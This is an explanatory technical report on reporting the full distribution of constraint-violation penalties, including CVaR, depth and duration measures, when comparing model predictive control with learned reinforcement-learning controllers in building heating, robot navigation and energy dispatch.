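# Reporting the distribution of constraint-violation penalties when comparing learned and optimisation-based controllers

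## The controllers, the costs and the constraints being compared

A constraint-violation penalty is an amount that an evaluator adds to an automatic controller's running cost whenever the system breaks a limit, for instance when a heated room gets too cold. A controller with a low average penalty can still occasionally break the limit badly, which is the reason for reporting the whole distribution of the penalty over many test runs. The problem arises in comparisons between an optimisation-based controller, which finds each action by solving an optimisation problem over a model of the system, and a learned policy, usually a neural network that maps observations directly to actions.

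In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) ran learned and optimisation-based controllers on a simulated heat pump that has to keep a room between a lower and an upper temperature using as little electricity as possible. The simulated house is in Brussels and has 192 m² of space, a 15 kW heat pump, floor heating and no cooling. Every 15 minutes the controller sets the compressor somewhere between off and full power. The temperature bounds sit around 22.5 °C and are tighter when the family is at home.

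### How each controller chooses an action

Model predictive control (MPC) is the most common optimisation-based method. Suppose it is 17:00 and the bounds will tighten at 20:00. The controller reads the room temperature and the weather forecast, and estimates the wall and floor temperatures, which it cannot measure. It then plans 96 compressor settings, one for each 15 minutes of the next 24 hours, searching for the sequence that its model of the house predicts will cost least. Floor heating is slow, so the best plan may well start heating at 18:00. The controller applies only the first setting in the plan. At 17:15 it measures again and solves the problem again with the 24-hour window moved forward by one step. Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same loop for MPC in general. Replanning provides feedback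 because, if the room has cooled faster than the model predicted, the next plan starts from the colder room.

Anticipating changes in the bounds matters a good deal here. The house's ordinary thermostat-style controller had no forecast of the bounds, and about half of its total violation occurred in the two hours after a change.

A learned policy does no planning at run time. Liebeskind and colleagues used a network that took in 27 numbers (the distance to each bound, the time, the previous setting, a few forecasts) and returned a compressor setting in 22 microseconds, where MPC needed about four seconds. The policy is trained beforehand by reinforcement learning. It runs the simulated house and after every step receives a reward equal to minus the energy used, minus a weighted penalty for any violation. A second network, the critic, learns to predict how much reward will follow from an action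 in a given situation, and the training algorithm shifts the policy towards actions for which the critic predicts more reward. Training in this study ran for 1.2 million steps. The finished policy will start heating at 18:00 only if heating early led to higher reward in training.

The other route is imitation learning, in which engineers run an MPC controller over many situations, record its actions, and train a network to reproduce them. *Accounting for Optimal Control in the Sizing of Isolated Hybrid Renewable Energy* (2026) states the objective as choosing network weights that minimise the gap between the network's policy and the expert's. The network is attractive because it skips the optimisation and so runs faster. However, as Reiter and colleagues point out, the usual training loss is the squared difference between the two actions, which ignores the costs in the original problem. A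 5% error in the compressor setting therefore counts the same in the middle of the temperature band as at the lower bound, where it can determine whether a violation occurs.

### Operating cost, violation and total cost

Write cₜ for the operating cost of step t, here the electricity. Write Tₜ for the room temperature and Lₜ and Uₜ for the lower and upper bounds. The violation at that step is

vₜ = max(0, Lₜ − Tₜ) + max(0, Tₜ − Uₜ)

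in kelvin (K). At most one of the two terms is above zero. The max(0, …) keeps only the positive part of each breach, so an hour spent comfortably inside the band contributes nothing. Without it, a warm afternoon would cancel out a freezing morning.

An episode is one complete test run from a given start under a given sequence of weather and other disturbances. If each step lasts Δt hours, the episode totals are

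C = Σ cₜ  V = Δt · Σ vₜ  J = C + wV

where C is the operating cost, V the violation in kelvin-hours, w the penalty weight (the price of one kelvin-hour), wV the penalty, and J the total cost. The same split holds for a single step, whose total cost is cₜ + w·Δt·vₜ. Say the heat pump uses €9 of electricity over an episode and the room spends two hours at 20.4 °C against a lower bound of 21 °C. Then V is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 kelvin-hours. At €2 per kelvin-hour the penalty is €2.40 and the total cost €11.40.

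Notation varies between papers. Liebeskind and colleagues write E for energy and C for the violation, and papers on safe reinforcement learning commonly use C where this report uses V.

The penalty weight that shapes a controller's behaviour can also differ from the weight an evaluator later applies to its recorded violations. A fair comparison uses the same evaluation weight for every controller, whatever weight each used internally.

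### Four ways to state the constraint

"Keep the room within its bounds" can mean at least four different things mathematically.

| Statement | In symbols | Controllers that typically use it |
|---|---|---|
| At every step | vₜ = 0 for all t | MPC; learned policies with a corrective last layer |
| With a stated probability | P(vₜ = 0) ≥ p | Stochastic MPC |
| On the expected episode total | E[V] ≤ d | Constrained reinforcement learning |
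| As a weighted penalty | minimise E[C + wV] | Ordinary reinforcement learning; MPC with softened bounds |

The every-step version is the natural reading of the requirement, but sometimes no controller can satisfy it. If an episode starts with the house too hot and there is no cooling, the first step already violates the constraint and the optimisation problem has no solution. Practical MPC therefore usually lets the predicted temperature cross the bound but adds a penalty when it does. A large enough penalty gives the same answer as the strict constraint wherever the strict constraint can be met. A learned policy can also be given a per-step constraint, but it needs a model to enforce it. In *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026) added a projection layer to a heating and ventilation policy. The layer uses a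 model to predict which actions should keep the next temperature in the band, and replaces the policy's action with the nearest of those.

A chance constraint requires a controller to satisfy a bound with a specified probability. In the building example in *Stochastic MPC with Online-optimized Policies and Closed-loop Guarantees* (2025), a room must stay above 21 °C with a probability of 70%. Stochastic MPC, which plans with a probability distribution for the disturbances, meets such a requirement by keeping a margin from the bound. In *Gaussian behaviors and stochastic data-driven control* (2026), the error in the weather forecast accumulates over the planning horizon, so the predicted average temperature has to stay well above the lower bound. A chance constraint does not limit the size of a violation, so temperatures of 20.9 °C and 15 °C count the same in the 30% of cases where the room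 may fall below 21 °C.

Constraining the expected episode total gives a constrained Markov decision process, a model in which the next state depends, with some randomness, on the current state and action, and the expected value of V must stay within a budget d. The depth of violations now matters because V sums it. But the expectation is taken over episodes, so many episodes without violations can offset a few with very large ones. Optimisation-based controllers can also use budgets. Shi and Jones (2026), in *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings*, built an MPC controller for which the user sets an allowed average violation per step. The controller relaxes the temperature bounds as unused budget builds up and tightens them again when the budget is exceeded. Their average is taken over time within one deployment rather than over episodes.

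The weighted penalty sets no limit on violations, so the controller accepts them whenever avoiding them costs more than w. At low weights, the optimal choice for the MPC controller in the Brussels house was to leave the heat pump off, which resulted in a violation of 2,390 kelvin-hours.

This makes it easy to end up comparing two controllers that are solving different problems. Liebeskind and colleagues note that earlier comparisons of MPC and reinforcement learning in buildings used a single formulation for each method, so any measured difference mixed the effect of the algorithm with the effect of how the constraints were formulated.

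### The Lagrange multiplier as an adjustable price

Reinforcement learning usually handles a budget by turning it back into a penalty whose weight moves during training. That weight is the Lagrange multiplier, λ. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current λ and updating λ itself:

λ ← λ + η(V̂ − d), kept between zero and a cap

Here V̂ is the current estimate of the expected violation and η is a step size. With a budget of 5 kelvin-hours, a step size of 0.1 and an estimated violation of 9, λ rises by 0.4. If the policy then becomes cautious and the estimate drops to 3, λ falls by 0.2. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the multiplier a learned price of constraint violation.

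The multiplier λ does not always settle. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) showed in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that the standard update oscillates and overshoots, which causes violations during training, and they added terms to damp it. A budget of zero creates a more basic problem, because V is never negative, so V̂ − d is never negative and the update can never lower λ. Liebeskind and colleagues set d to zero, and λ hit its cap of 100 in all ten training runs. Their "constrained" policies in effect ended up with a fixed penalty weight, which the experimenters had chosen by setting the cap.

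λ is discarded after training, so the deployed network does not keep a running total of violations or increase the penalty on them if the winter is colder than those in the training data.

### Why violations still happen

An MPC constraint applies to the predicted temperature, not the real one. Shi and Jones list the usual reasons for a gap in buildings: model mismatch, weather forecast errors, equipment limits, and bounds that the designers softened so that the problem always has a solution. Even in the Brussels simulation, where the forecasts were exact, the model's temperature error was about 0.25 K on data it had not been fitted to.

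A learned policy has other weaknesses, because the network only approximates the best action and is trained on only a sample of situations. Reiter and colleagues write that such policies generalise outside their training data to some extent, but with hardly any predictable behaviour or guarantees, so practitioners have to make sure that training covers the states the policy will meet. A policy trained to imitate MPC reproduces the MPC's errors and adds its own imitation error. Researchers have bounded the imitation error either by estimating from samples how often it exceeds a threshold or by solving a further optimisation problem for the worst case. These bounds limit how far the policy departs from the MPC, but they don't account for errors in the MPC's model of the building.

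In the Brussels tests, every controller built to respect the bounds violated them. The strictest MPC version averaged 4.3 kelvin-hours of violation per two-week episode, and the two policies trained with a multiplier averaged 7.5 and 12.7. Some violation was unavoidable because episodes could begin outside the bounds. MPC also had more information, including exact forecasts of the heat given off by people and appliances, so the gap does not reflect the difference in method alone. These figures are means over three test episodes, so they cannot show how large the violation might be in a rare bad episode.

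There is even less evidence from the field. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) ran one controller of each type for a month each in an occupied house in Indiana. Energy savings were similar, at 18.1% for MPC and 20.9% for reinforcement learning, with wide, overlapping confidence intervals. Comfort was acceptable under MPC, but the occupants reported discomfort three times under the learned controller, once shortly after installation and twice about halfway through. The energy figures alone would not have shown these complaints. The learned controller planned with a model of the house that it had learned, so it falls somewhere between the two families, and one month per controller in a single house is too little data for firm conclusions.

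### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Two standard statistics describe the bad end of a distribution. Let X be the quantity of interest per episode (the violation V, the penalty wV or the total cost J; a report should name which), and let α be the fraction of worst episodes to look at. Value at risk (VaR) is a high quantile:

VaR α = the smallest x for which P(X ≤ x) ≥ 1 − α

So VaR 0.05 is the level that X exceeds in at most 5% of episodes. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst fraction α:

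CVaR α = (1/α) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1

where F⁻¹(u) is the u-quantile of X. When X has a continuous distribution, this is simply the mean of X given that it is at or above its VaR.

The estimate of CVaR at level α from n test episodes is the mean of the largest αn of the sorted episode values X₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ X₍ₙ₎. For 100 episodes, the estimate of CVaR 0.1 is the mean of the ten largest values, X₍₉₁₎ to X₍₁₀₀₎, and the matching estimate of VaR 0.1 is X₍₉₀₎. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses this CVaR estimator for learned policies.

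In one illustration, 90 episodes have a violation cost of zero and ten have a cost of 100. The mean is 10, well within the budget of 25, while CVaR 0.1 is 100. VaR 0.1 is zero because 90% of episodes have zero cost. If one more episode had a cost of 100, VaR would rise from 0 to 100 and CVaR would not change. CVaR is the better summary of severity because VaR marks where the tail begins but does not measure how far it extends.

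Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, gave an equivalent formula that does not require the VaR first:

CVaR α = the minimum over z of z + E[max(0, X − z)] / α

Replacing the expectation with a sample average gives an estimator that also works when αn is not a whole number. With 50 episodes and α = 0.05, the tail holds 2.5 episodes, so the estimate is the sum of the two largest values and half of the third largest, divided by 2.5.

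Papers index CVaR in two ways. Rockafellar and Uryasev use the confidence level, commonly 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99, so their CVaR 0.9 is the average of the worst 10%, the same quantity as CVaR 0.1 above. In recent work on learned policies, Tetteh and Fleming use the tail fraction, whereas *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) uses the confidence level, with 0.95 meaning the worst 5%. In the 100-episode example, someone who took "CVaR 0.9" to mean the worst 90% of episodes would compute about 11 instead of 100. A paper whose CVaR formula divides by α is using the tail fraction, and one that divides by 1 − α is using the confidence level.

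## What a mean cost leaves out

In the earlier example from Tetteh and Fleming, a policy had no penalty in 90 episodes and a penalty of 100 in each of the other ten, so its mean of 10 met the budget of 25. A policy with a penalty of exactly 10 in every episode would have the same mean, and so would one with no penalty in 99 episodes and a penalty of 1,000 in the other. Someone who sees only the mean cannot tell these policies apart before installing one.

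### How large the tail can be for a given mean

The mean does put a ceiling on the tail, because violations are never negative. Suppose n test episodes have a mean violation cost of m, so that together they cost nm. The worst tenth cannot cost more than all the episodes together, so those n/10 episodes average at most nm ÷ (n/10) = 10m. For a general tail fraction α, with F⁻¹(u) again the u-quantile of X,

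α · CVaR α = ∫ F⁻¹(u) du from 1 − α to 1 ≤ ∫ F⁻¹(u) du from 0 to 1 = E[X]

The inequality holds because F⁻¹(u) is never below zero, so widening the range of integration can only add to the result. Dividing by α gives

CVaR α ≤ E[X] / α

If the mean episode cost is 25, the mean over the worst 10% of episodes (CVaR 0.1) can be anywhere from 25, when every episode has the same cost, to 250, when the other 90% have zero cost. The mean over the worst 1% can be as high as 2,500. Hou and colleagues make a similar point in the BCPPO study with a policy that has zero cost in 95% of episodes and a cost of L in the rest. Its mean cost is 0.05L, so it meets a budget of 25 even when L is 500.

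The 90-in-100 policy has a CVaR 0.1 of 100, the maximum possible for a mean cost of 10 (10 ÷ 0.1 = 100). The policy with a single episode at 1,000 has the same CVaR 0.1, because its ten worst episodes also average 100. CVaR 0.01 distinguishes them, at 100 for the first policy and 1,000 for the second.

The bound guarantees that a controller whose true mean is 2.5 or less has a CVaR 0.1 of at most 25, whatever the shape of its distribution. A mean of 2.5 is a demanding target, since it is a tenth of the budget. Multiplying the ratio of CVaR to mean by α gives the share of all violation cost that fell in the worst fraction α of episodes. If CVaR 0.1 is five times the mean, the worst tenth of episodes produced half of the cost.

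The mean's upper bound on CVaR can fail for total cost when operating cost can be negative. A battery that sells power might earn €50 in nine episodes out of ten and lose €450 in the tenth, giving a mean cost of zero and a CVaR 0.1 of €450. An evaluator should apply the bound to the violation or the penalty alone.

### Tails of learned policies in navigation

Tetteh and Fleming measured how large the tail is in Safety-Gymnasium, a suite of simulated robot tasks. In the navigation tasks, a robot has to reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. Each time step adds one to the cost for every type of violation taking place. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps and has a total cost budget of 25.

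They tested five standard algorithms that all train a policy to keep its expected episode cost within the budget. SAC-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian do this with a Lagrange multiplier, while CPO and FOCOPS use other update rules. After training, they ran each final policy for 100 episodes, each with a new layout, and averaged the results over the available training runs.

| Task | Algorithm | Runs | Return | Mean cost | CVaR 0.1 | Share of cost in worst tenth |
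|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 24% |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 23% |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 26% |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 42% |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 73% |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 40% |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 89% |
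| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 29% |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 45% |

Return is the total reward for doing the task, so higher is better. The last column follows from the two before it.

Every CVaR is 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget, but eight of the nine rows also have means over budget, so an evaluator using only means would have rejected those eight too. The three best performers on PointGoal1 have a more basic problem than a heavy tail. SAC-Lagrangian, for example, still has an average cost of about 40 without the worst tenth of its episodes.

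CPO's mean cost on PointGoal1 is misleading. The mean of 19 is within the budget, but the worst tenth of episodes average 139 (the CVaR), which is 5.6 times the budget. The rest average only about 6. Judging by the mean alone would therefore have accepted an unsafe policy, though there was little reason to deploy it, because CPO barely does the task. Its return was 2.9, while three other algorithms got more than 25.

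The same happened when Tetteh and Fleming compared three methods on four navigation and four locomotion tasks. Their own method, OQ-SAC, penalises each action by the average of the worst quarter of the cost outcomes that its critics predict. On the navigation task PointPush1, it had a mean cost of 20 and a CVaR 0.1 of 204. They give the ratio as 10.2, which exceeds the maximum possible value of 10 only because of rounding, since a mean of 20.4 would be printed as 20. A ratio this close to the maximum means that nearly all the violation cost fell in the worst tenth of episodes.

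SAC-Lagrangian on PointPush1 had a mean cost of 8 and a CVaR of 76. It was one of only two of the 24 combinations of method and task whose seed-averaged mean was within budget while the seed-averaged CVaR was above it. Both combinations had returns of about zero.

The share of episodes within budget can mislead in a similar way. In a test with a single training seed, Tetteh and Fleming varied the number of hazards on PointGoal1. With two hazards, OQ-SAC stayed within budget in 94 of 100 episodes and had a CVaR 0.1 of 116. With four hazards, it stayed within budget in only 62 episodes, but its CVaR was lower, at 82. The six over-budget episodes in the two-hazard case must have had an average cost of at least 177, because the ten worst episodes had a total cost of 1,162, and the four of those that were within budget contributed at most 100.

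### Why locomotion was easier, and why tighter constraints failed in navigation

In the locomotion tasks, the robot has to run and incurs a cost of one for every step above a speed limit. The tail was often controllable in these tasks. OQ-SAC kept CVaR 0.1 at or below 25 on every training seed for three of the four robots. For the fourth, one of the five seeds exceeded 25, reaching 28.3. SAC-Lagrangian, which constrains only the mean, kept the tail within budget on two robots. Whenever the seed-averaged tail was over budget in locomotion, so was the seed-averaged mean.

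Training with a stricter budget than the real one also helped. Tetteh and Fleming trained SAC-Lagrangian with internal budgets of 10 and 5, judged the policies against 25, and got policies with safe tails on both robots they tried. PPO-Lagrangian reached a safe tail on one robot but failed on the other at every setting. Neither 10 nor 5 is low enough for the bound to guarantee a CVaR of at most 25, so the success depended on the shape of the cost distribution. It also comes from only one seed per setting.

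For navigation they tried four stronger kinds of constraint:

- A network predicts whether the robot can still avoid a violation. The policy pursues reward where it can, and minimises the predicted violation elsewhere.
- The policy observes how much of its budget remains. Once the budget runs out, a negative penalty replaces the task reward.
- The Lagrange multiplier responds to the tail of the ten latest training episodes instead of the mean. With ten episodes, CVaR 0.1 is simply the worst one.
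- A critic predicts 32 quantiles of future cost for each state and action, and the policy pays a penalty based on the upper ones.

All four failed in the same way. As the penalty on cost grew, the return fell towards zero, while CVaR 0.1 on PointGoal1 stayed above about 130 and often rose. None of the 17 configurations measured there came within budget, and the two kinds repeated on PointButton1 ended at 200 to 420. So a policy can lose almost all of its performance and still have a dangerous tail.

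Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the difference depends on how often a policy can produce an episode that is both safe and productive. A running robot can stay under a speed limit and still cover ground. For the two robots they examined this way, OQ-SAC stayed within budget in 99.5% to 100% of episodes and achieved high returns. In PointButton1, the hazards may lie where the robot has to go to complete the task, and only 7% of episodes were safe.

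This explanation is plausible but unproven, since the tasks with a controllable tail were all locomotion tasks and the rest were all navigation tasks. The measurements are also imprecise, because most results come from three training seeds and each run's CVaR averages only ten episodes. For OQ-SAC on PointPush1, the CVaR was 204, with a standard deviation of 139 across the three seeds.

### How often the mean and the tail disagree

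The BCPPO study gives a better idea of how common the problem is. Hou and colleagues trained seven methods on five tasks with five seeds each. Of the 175 resulting policies, 18 (10%) met the budget on mean cost but had a CVaR above it, and most combinations of method and task did not show this pattern. The share was somewhat higher among policies that met the mean budget, since only those can show the pattern. One clear case was PPO-Lagrangian on a pushing task, which had a mean cost of 0.44 per step and a CVaR of 1.33 against a budget of 0.65.

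The count of 18 depends heavily on the set-up. Hou and colleagues replaced the tasks' own violation costs with an artificial cost that combined a small penalty for the effort of each action with a penalty of 5 or 10 whenever the length of the observation vector exceeded 15. They designed this as a stress test in which costs could spike occasionally while the mean stayed acceptable. The threshold does not correspond to the same physical event in each task. They also ran only 20 test episodes per policy, so the "worst 5%" was a single episode, and one bad episode was enough to put a policy among the 18.

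How loose the budget is also matters. On the four-legged robot task, the budget was 3.4 per step, and six of the seven methods had average tails below 0.8. With a budget that loose, a policy can pass on both measures even if its tail is several times its mean.

Together, the two studies show that a mean cost within budget does not guarantee the same for the tail, though the two measures agree most of the time. Neither study included an optimisation-based controller, so their results cannot show whether MPC has a larger or smaller tail relative to its mean than learned controllers do.

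### The case for expected cost

The mean is sometimes the right criterion, and a tail measure would then lead to a worse choice. Suppose each violation has a price, such as a grid operator's charge for every kilowatt-hour of imbalance, and the company running the controller pays it over thousands of episodes. If the costs of the 90-in-100 policy are the full bill in euros, an episode costs €10 on average, with a standard deviation of 100 × √(0.1 × 0.9) = €30. Over 10,000 independent episodes, the expected bill is €100,000, with a standard deviation of only €3,000.

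A rival controller that cost exactly €12 in every episode would have a CVaR 0.1 of €12, against €100 for the first controller. But over the 10,000 episodes it would cost €20,000 more on average, which is more than six standard deviations of the first controller's total. A company that chose the rival would be paying €2 an episode to avoid fluctuations that barely affect its total costs.

Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, accepts that expected value can be useful to a decision maker who focuses on average losses, but considers it insufficient for a risk-averse one, who puts more weight on the extremes. Paté-Cornell also separates the analysis of a risk, which should set out the probabilities and losses, from the decision maker's preferences. An evaluator who publishes only the mean in effect assumes that the reader is risk-neutral. If the evaluator publishes the distribution,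 a risk-neutral reader can still use the mean.

The averaging argument also requires roughly independent episodes, and weather often makes them dependent. If 1,000 houses run the 90-in-100 policy and the same cold spells cause all their bad episodes, the operator pays €100,000 in one period out of ten and nothing in the rest. If the houses were independent, the bill would be close to €10,000 every period. The long-run mean is the same in both cases, but the operator needs far larger reserves when the bad episodes coincide. Paté-Cornell treats floods and earthquakes as a central difficulty in risk analysis because they too affect many components of a system at once.

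### Where the case for the mean breaks down

A penalty of wV may misprice violations because it charges the same for every kelvin-hour. Ten kelvin-hours of cold in one episode out of ten might burst a pipe, whereas one kelvin-hour in each of the ten would bother nobody. Both patterns have a mean violation of one kelvin-hour and, at €2 per kelvin-hour, a mean penalty of €2. If the concentrated pattern bursts a pipe and that costs €500, it costs an average of €50 more per episode.

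Expected cost would still be a sound criterion in this example if the penalty included the cost of the pipe, but a reader can't add that cost afterwards from the mean alone. Reporting mean operating cost and mean violation separately lets a reader try a different penalty weight, because E[C + wV] = E[C] + wE[V] for any w. If the penalty rises faster than in proportion to the violation, the reader needs the violations for each episode. Errors in a proportional penalty matter too. Liebeskind and colleagues found that the penalty weight and the way the comfort bounds were stated affected energy use more than the choice of algorithm did.

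In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) object to defining risk as probability times consequence, because this equates a rare, severe accident with a frequent, mild one. With many possible accidents, the sum of these products is the expected damage, which is the mean of what they call the risk curve. The curve gives, for each level of damage, the probability of damage at least that large, and they argue that the whole curve is the risk. Where an accident can cause different kinds of damage, such as deaths and loss of property, they give each kind its own axis.

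In the heated house, the electricity saved in nine mild episodes benefits whoever pays the bill, but a frail occupant bears the cold in the tenth, and the savings don't undo an injury. Averaging is also hard to justify if a violation can end operation altogether, since an operator that goes bankrupt, for example, has no later episodes in which to recover the loss. CVaR is only a partial remedy because it still averages within the tail. Ten episodes at 100 gave the same CVaR 0.1 as one at 1,000, and treating the two as equal is unacceptable if a cost of 1,000 stands for a death.

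Finally, a rare but severe violation may not occur during the test. A violation with a 1% chance per episode has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 test episodes. If it carries a penalty of 5,000 and doesn't appear, a controller with a test mean cost of 10 has a true mean of about 60. Every statistic computed from the test, including CVaR, would miss this violation, and so would a plot of the full distribution of test costs.

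Critics made a similar complaint about the Reactor Safety Study, an assessment of accidents at nuclear power plants, saying that no list of accident scenarios could ever be complete. Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding a category for everything not on the list and estimating its probability from the evidence, including the fact that nothing in the category has happened yet. They also pointed out that incompleteness alone cannot count against one option, since every alternative has the same weakness.

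That last argument applies only partly to controllers. A cold spell missing from the test is missing for both controllers. But a learned policy may behave unpredictably in a state its training did not cover, and an MPC controller may fail because its solver runs out of time. The events missing from the test therefore differ between the two, and so may their probabilities.

Paté-Cornell recommends including extreme events even when their probabilities look small, and making any decision to ignore one explicit. Near misses are useful evidence about such events. Several occurred before the 2010 BP oil well disaster in the Gulf of Mexico, and the crew carried on, hoping that no catastrophe would happen on their watch. The usual definition of a violation leaves out near misses, because an hour spent 0.1 K inside the lower bound counts as zero, the same as an hour in the middle of the band. Recording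 the smallest margin in each episode would preserve this evidence.

### Separate averages in earlier dispatch comparisons

Many published comparisons contain too little information for any of these checks. Two 2023 papers on energy dispatch, the scheduling of generators and batteries, are examples of this older practice. *Optimal Energy System Scheduling Using A Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Hou, Vergara and colleagues, 2023) compared learned policies with an optimiser that had a perfect forecast of the next 24 hours. Over 30 test days, a standard learned policy called DDPG cost 47.3% more than the optimum on average and left an average power imbalance of 0.14 MW. The paper's proposed method, which picks each action by solving an optimisation problem built from the trained network, cost 13.7% more and left no imbalance.

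For the paper's own method, the average imbalance is enough to describe those 30 days, because it is zero, and non-negative imbalances can average zero only if every one is zero. For DDPG, its average could result from a small shortfall every day or a serious one on a few days. The paper gives some reason to suspect the latter, since in a larger version of the system most of the imbalances during training occurred on days of peak load.

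*A Constraint Enforcement Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Hou, Salazar Duque and colleagues, 2023) reports results for batteries in a distribution network in the same way, with average cost error in one column and the average number of voltage violations in another. DDPG averaged 45 violations. This count measures how often the voltage left its permitted range, but not how far. With a lower limit of 0.95 of the nominal voltage, 45 time steps at 0.949 would give the same count as 45 at 0.85.

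The habit has continued in direct comparisons with MPC. In *Comparison of machine learning and MPC methods*, Mueller, de Jongh and colleagues tested controllers for home batteries in a simulated German grid with 13 households. Their main results report violation counts separately from the year's total objective, which rewards smoother power flows. With the worst-case forecasts, a policy that imitated MPC scored 12.04 and the nonlinear MPC controller scored 12.11, where lower is better. The objective alone would therefore rank the imitation policy slightly ahead, even though it had 431 grid violations and the MPC controller had 279.

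Mueller and colleagues also plotted the range of voltages and equipment loads for each controller under the best-case forecasts. The plot shows the worst value each controller reached, but not how the violations were distributed over the year. Their test covered 34,848 quarter-hours, or 363 days, which would have been enough to plot a distribution of daily violations for every controller.

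## Measuring a violation and putting a price on it

Plotting a distribution of daily violations requires summarising each day's violation as one number, and the choice of measure can change which controller looks worse. The table shows three ways a heated room could accumulate the same 2 kelvin-hours (K·h) of violation over a fortnight.

| What happened | Breaches | Time outside | Peak depth | Depth × time | Depth² × time |
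|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 K too cold for ten hours | 1 | 10 h | 0.2 K | 2 K·h | 0.4 K²·h |
| 0.5 K too cold for an hour on four mornings | 4 | 4 h | 0.5 K | 2 K·h | 1 K²·h |
| 4 K too cold for half an hour | 1 | 0.5 h | 4 K | 2 K·h | 8 K²·h |

The four cold mornings are worst by number of breaches, and the long dip that hardly anyone would notice is worst by time outside the bounds. The half-hour at 4 K is worst by both peak depth and squared depth. All three have the same kelvin-hour total.

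### Count, duration and depth

Violation counts are the easiest measure to collect and the least informative. *SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, reports the share of episodes with any violation but warns that this figure does not distinguish a single brief violation from sustained or repeated ones. It also records how often each safety rule applied, because a robot that stalls early has few chances to break a rule and so looks safe.

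Some papers also report the size of violations, but only for episodes that go over budget. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) gives the share of training episodes over budget and the average excess within those episodes. The second figure can get worse when a controller improves. Suppose ten of 100 episodes are over budget, nine by 1 unit and one by 91. The average excess is then 10. If an engineer fixes the nine small violations, it rises to 91. Multiplying the two figures avoids this problem because the product is the average excess over all episodes, which falls from 1 to 0.91.

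Whether depth or duration matters more depends on the physical quantity. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) analysed 22,500 episodes of robots that act on camera images and written instructions. When a robot pressed too hard, it typically did so for under 2% of the episode, and the longest stretch lasted 50 to 200 milliseconds. Peak force is therefore a much more informative measure of such an event than duration. Violations involving displaced or tilted objects are different because they accumulate.

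An evaluator can combine criteria to catch deep, cumulative and persistent violations. In one simulated navigation task, *Risk-Triggered Search* (2026) marks an episode as violating if the moving disk pushes more than 0.501 pixels into a wall in one step, adds more than 1.001 pixels of penetration in total, or stays in the wall for three consecutive steps. The yes-or-no result doesn't show how large the violation was.

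For room temperature, kelvin-hours are a reasonable default because they combine depth and duration, but they don't show how the violation was spread over time. Shi and Jones tested a budget of 0.005 K·h per 15-minute step, which is an average of only 0.02 K. Over two weeks it adds up to 6.7 K·h, about the same total as two hours at 3.4 K below the bound. It is safest to store the depth at every time step, since every measure in the table can be calculated from it.

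### Linear and steeper charges

The linear penalty wV suits harm that grows in proportion to the violation, such as a contract charge per unit of energy not delivered. When larger violations do disproportionately more damage, such as bursting a pipe, the penalty should rise faster. For example, in the scoring rule of the building competition that Chen and colleagues used, the comfort penalty is linear up to 5 K outside the band and quadratic beyond that.

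A penalty that grows faster than the violation can be applied to each time step or to the episode total, and the results differ. Ten hours at 1 K and one hour at 10 K both total 10 K·h. Squaring the depth at each step gives 10 and 100 K²·h, but squaring the total gives the same result for both. The first method penalises depth and the second penalises accumulation, so a report has to specify which it used. Some harms call for a fixed penalty instead. For example, a circuit breaker that trips at a limit causes the same outage however far the current exceeded it.

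### Several constraints

Violations measured in volts and kelvins cannot be added together until each is given a penalty weight. Even constraints with the same unit are worth reporting separately. Shi and Jones gave each zone of a simulated two-zone building its own violation budget and compared the result with the building's default controller. Violations in individual zones fell by 9.4% to 64.3%. A building-wide total would have hidden this spread, which matters because an improvement in one room does not help the person in a colder room next door.

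If violations are recorded separately as V₁, V₂ and so on, the penalty is w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + …, and a reader who disagrees with a weight can change it. Liebeskind and colleagues merged the upper and lower temperature bounds into one violation. This is harmless if a kelvin too warm matters as much as a kelvin too cold, but otherwise readers can't weight the two differently, because they can't be separated afterwards.

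If nobody can agree on the relative weights of different constraints, the constraints can be ranked instead. *Robust constraint satisfaction* (Kerrigan, 2000) describes an optimisation that minimises the number of violations among prioritised constraints. This avoids weighting constraints against each other, but counting violations ignores how large each one is.

### Slack must not cancel a breach

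Clipping each step at zero keeps slack out of V, but slack in one episode can still cancel a breach in another when an evaluator compares episode totals with a budget. Suppose the budget is 10 K·h a day and a controller produces 4 K·h on Monday and 16 K·h on Tuesday. The differences from the budget are −6 and +6 K·h, so averaging them before clipping gives an excess of zero. Clipping each day's difference before summing gives an excess of 6 K·h, all from Tuesday.

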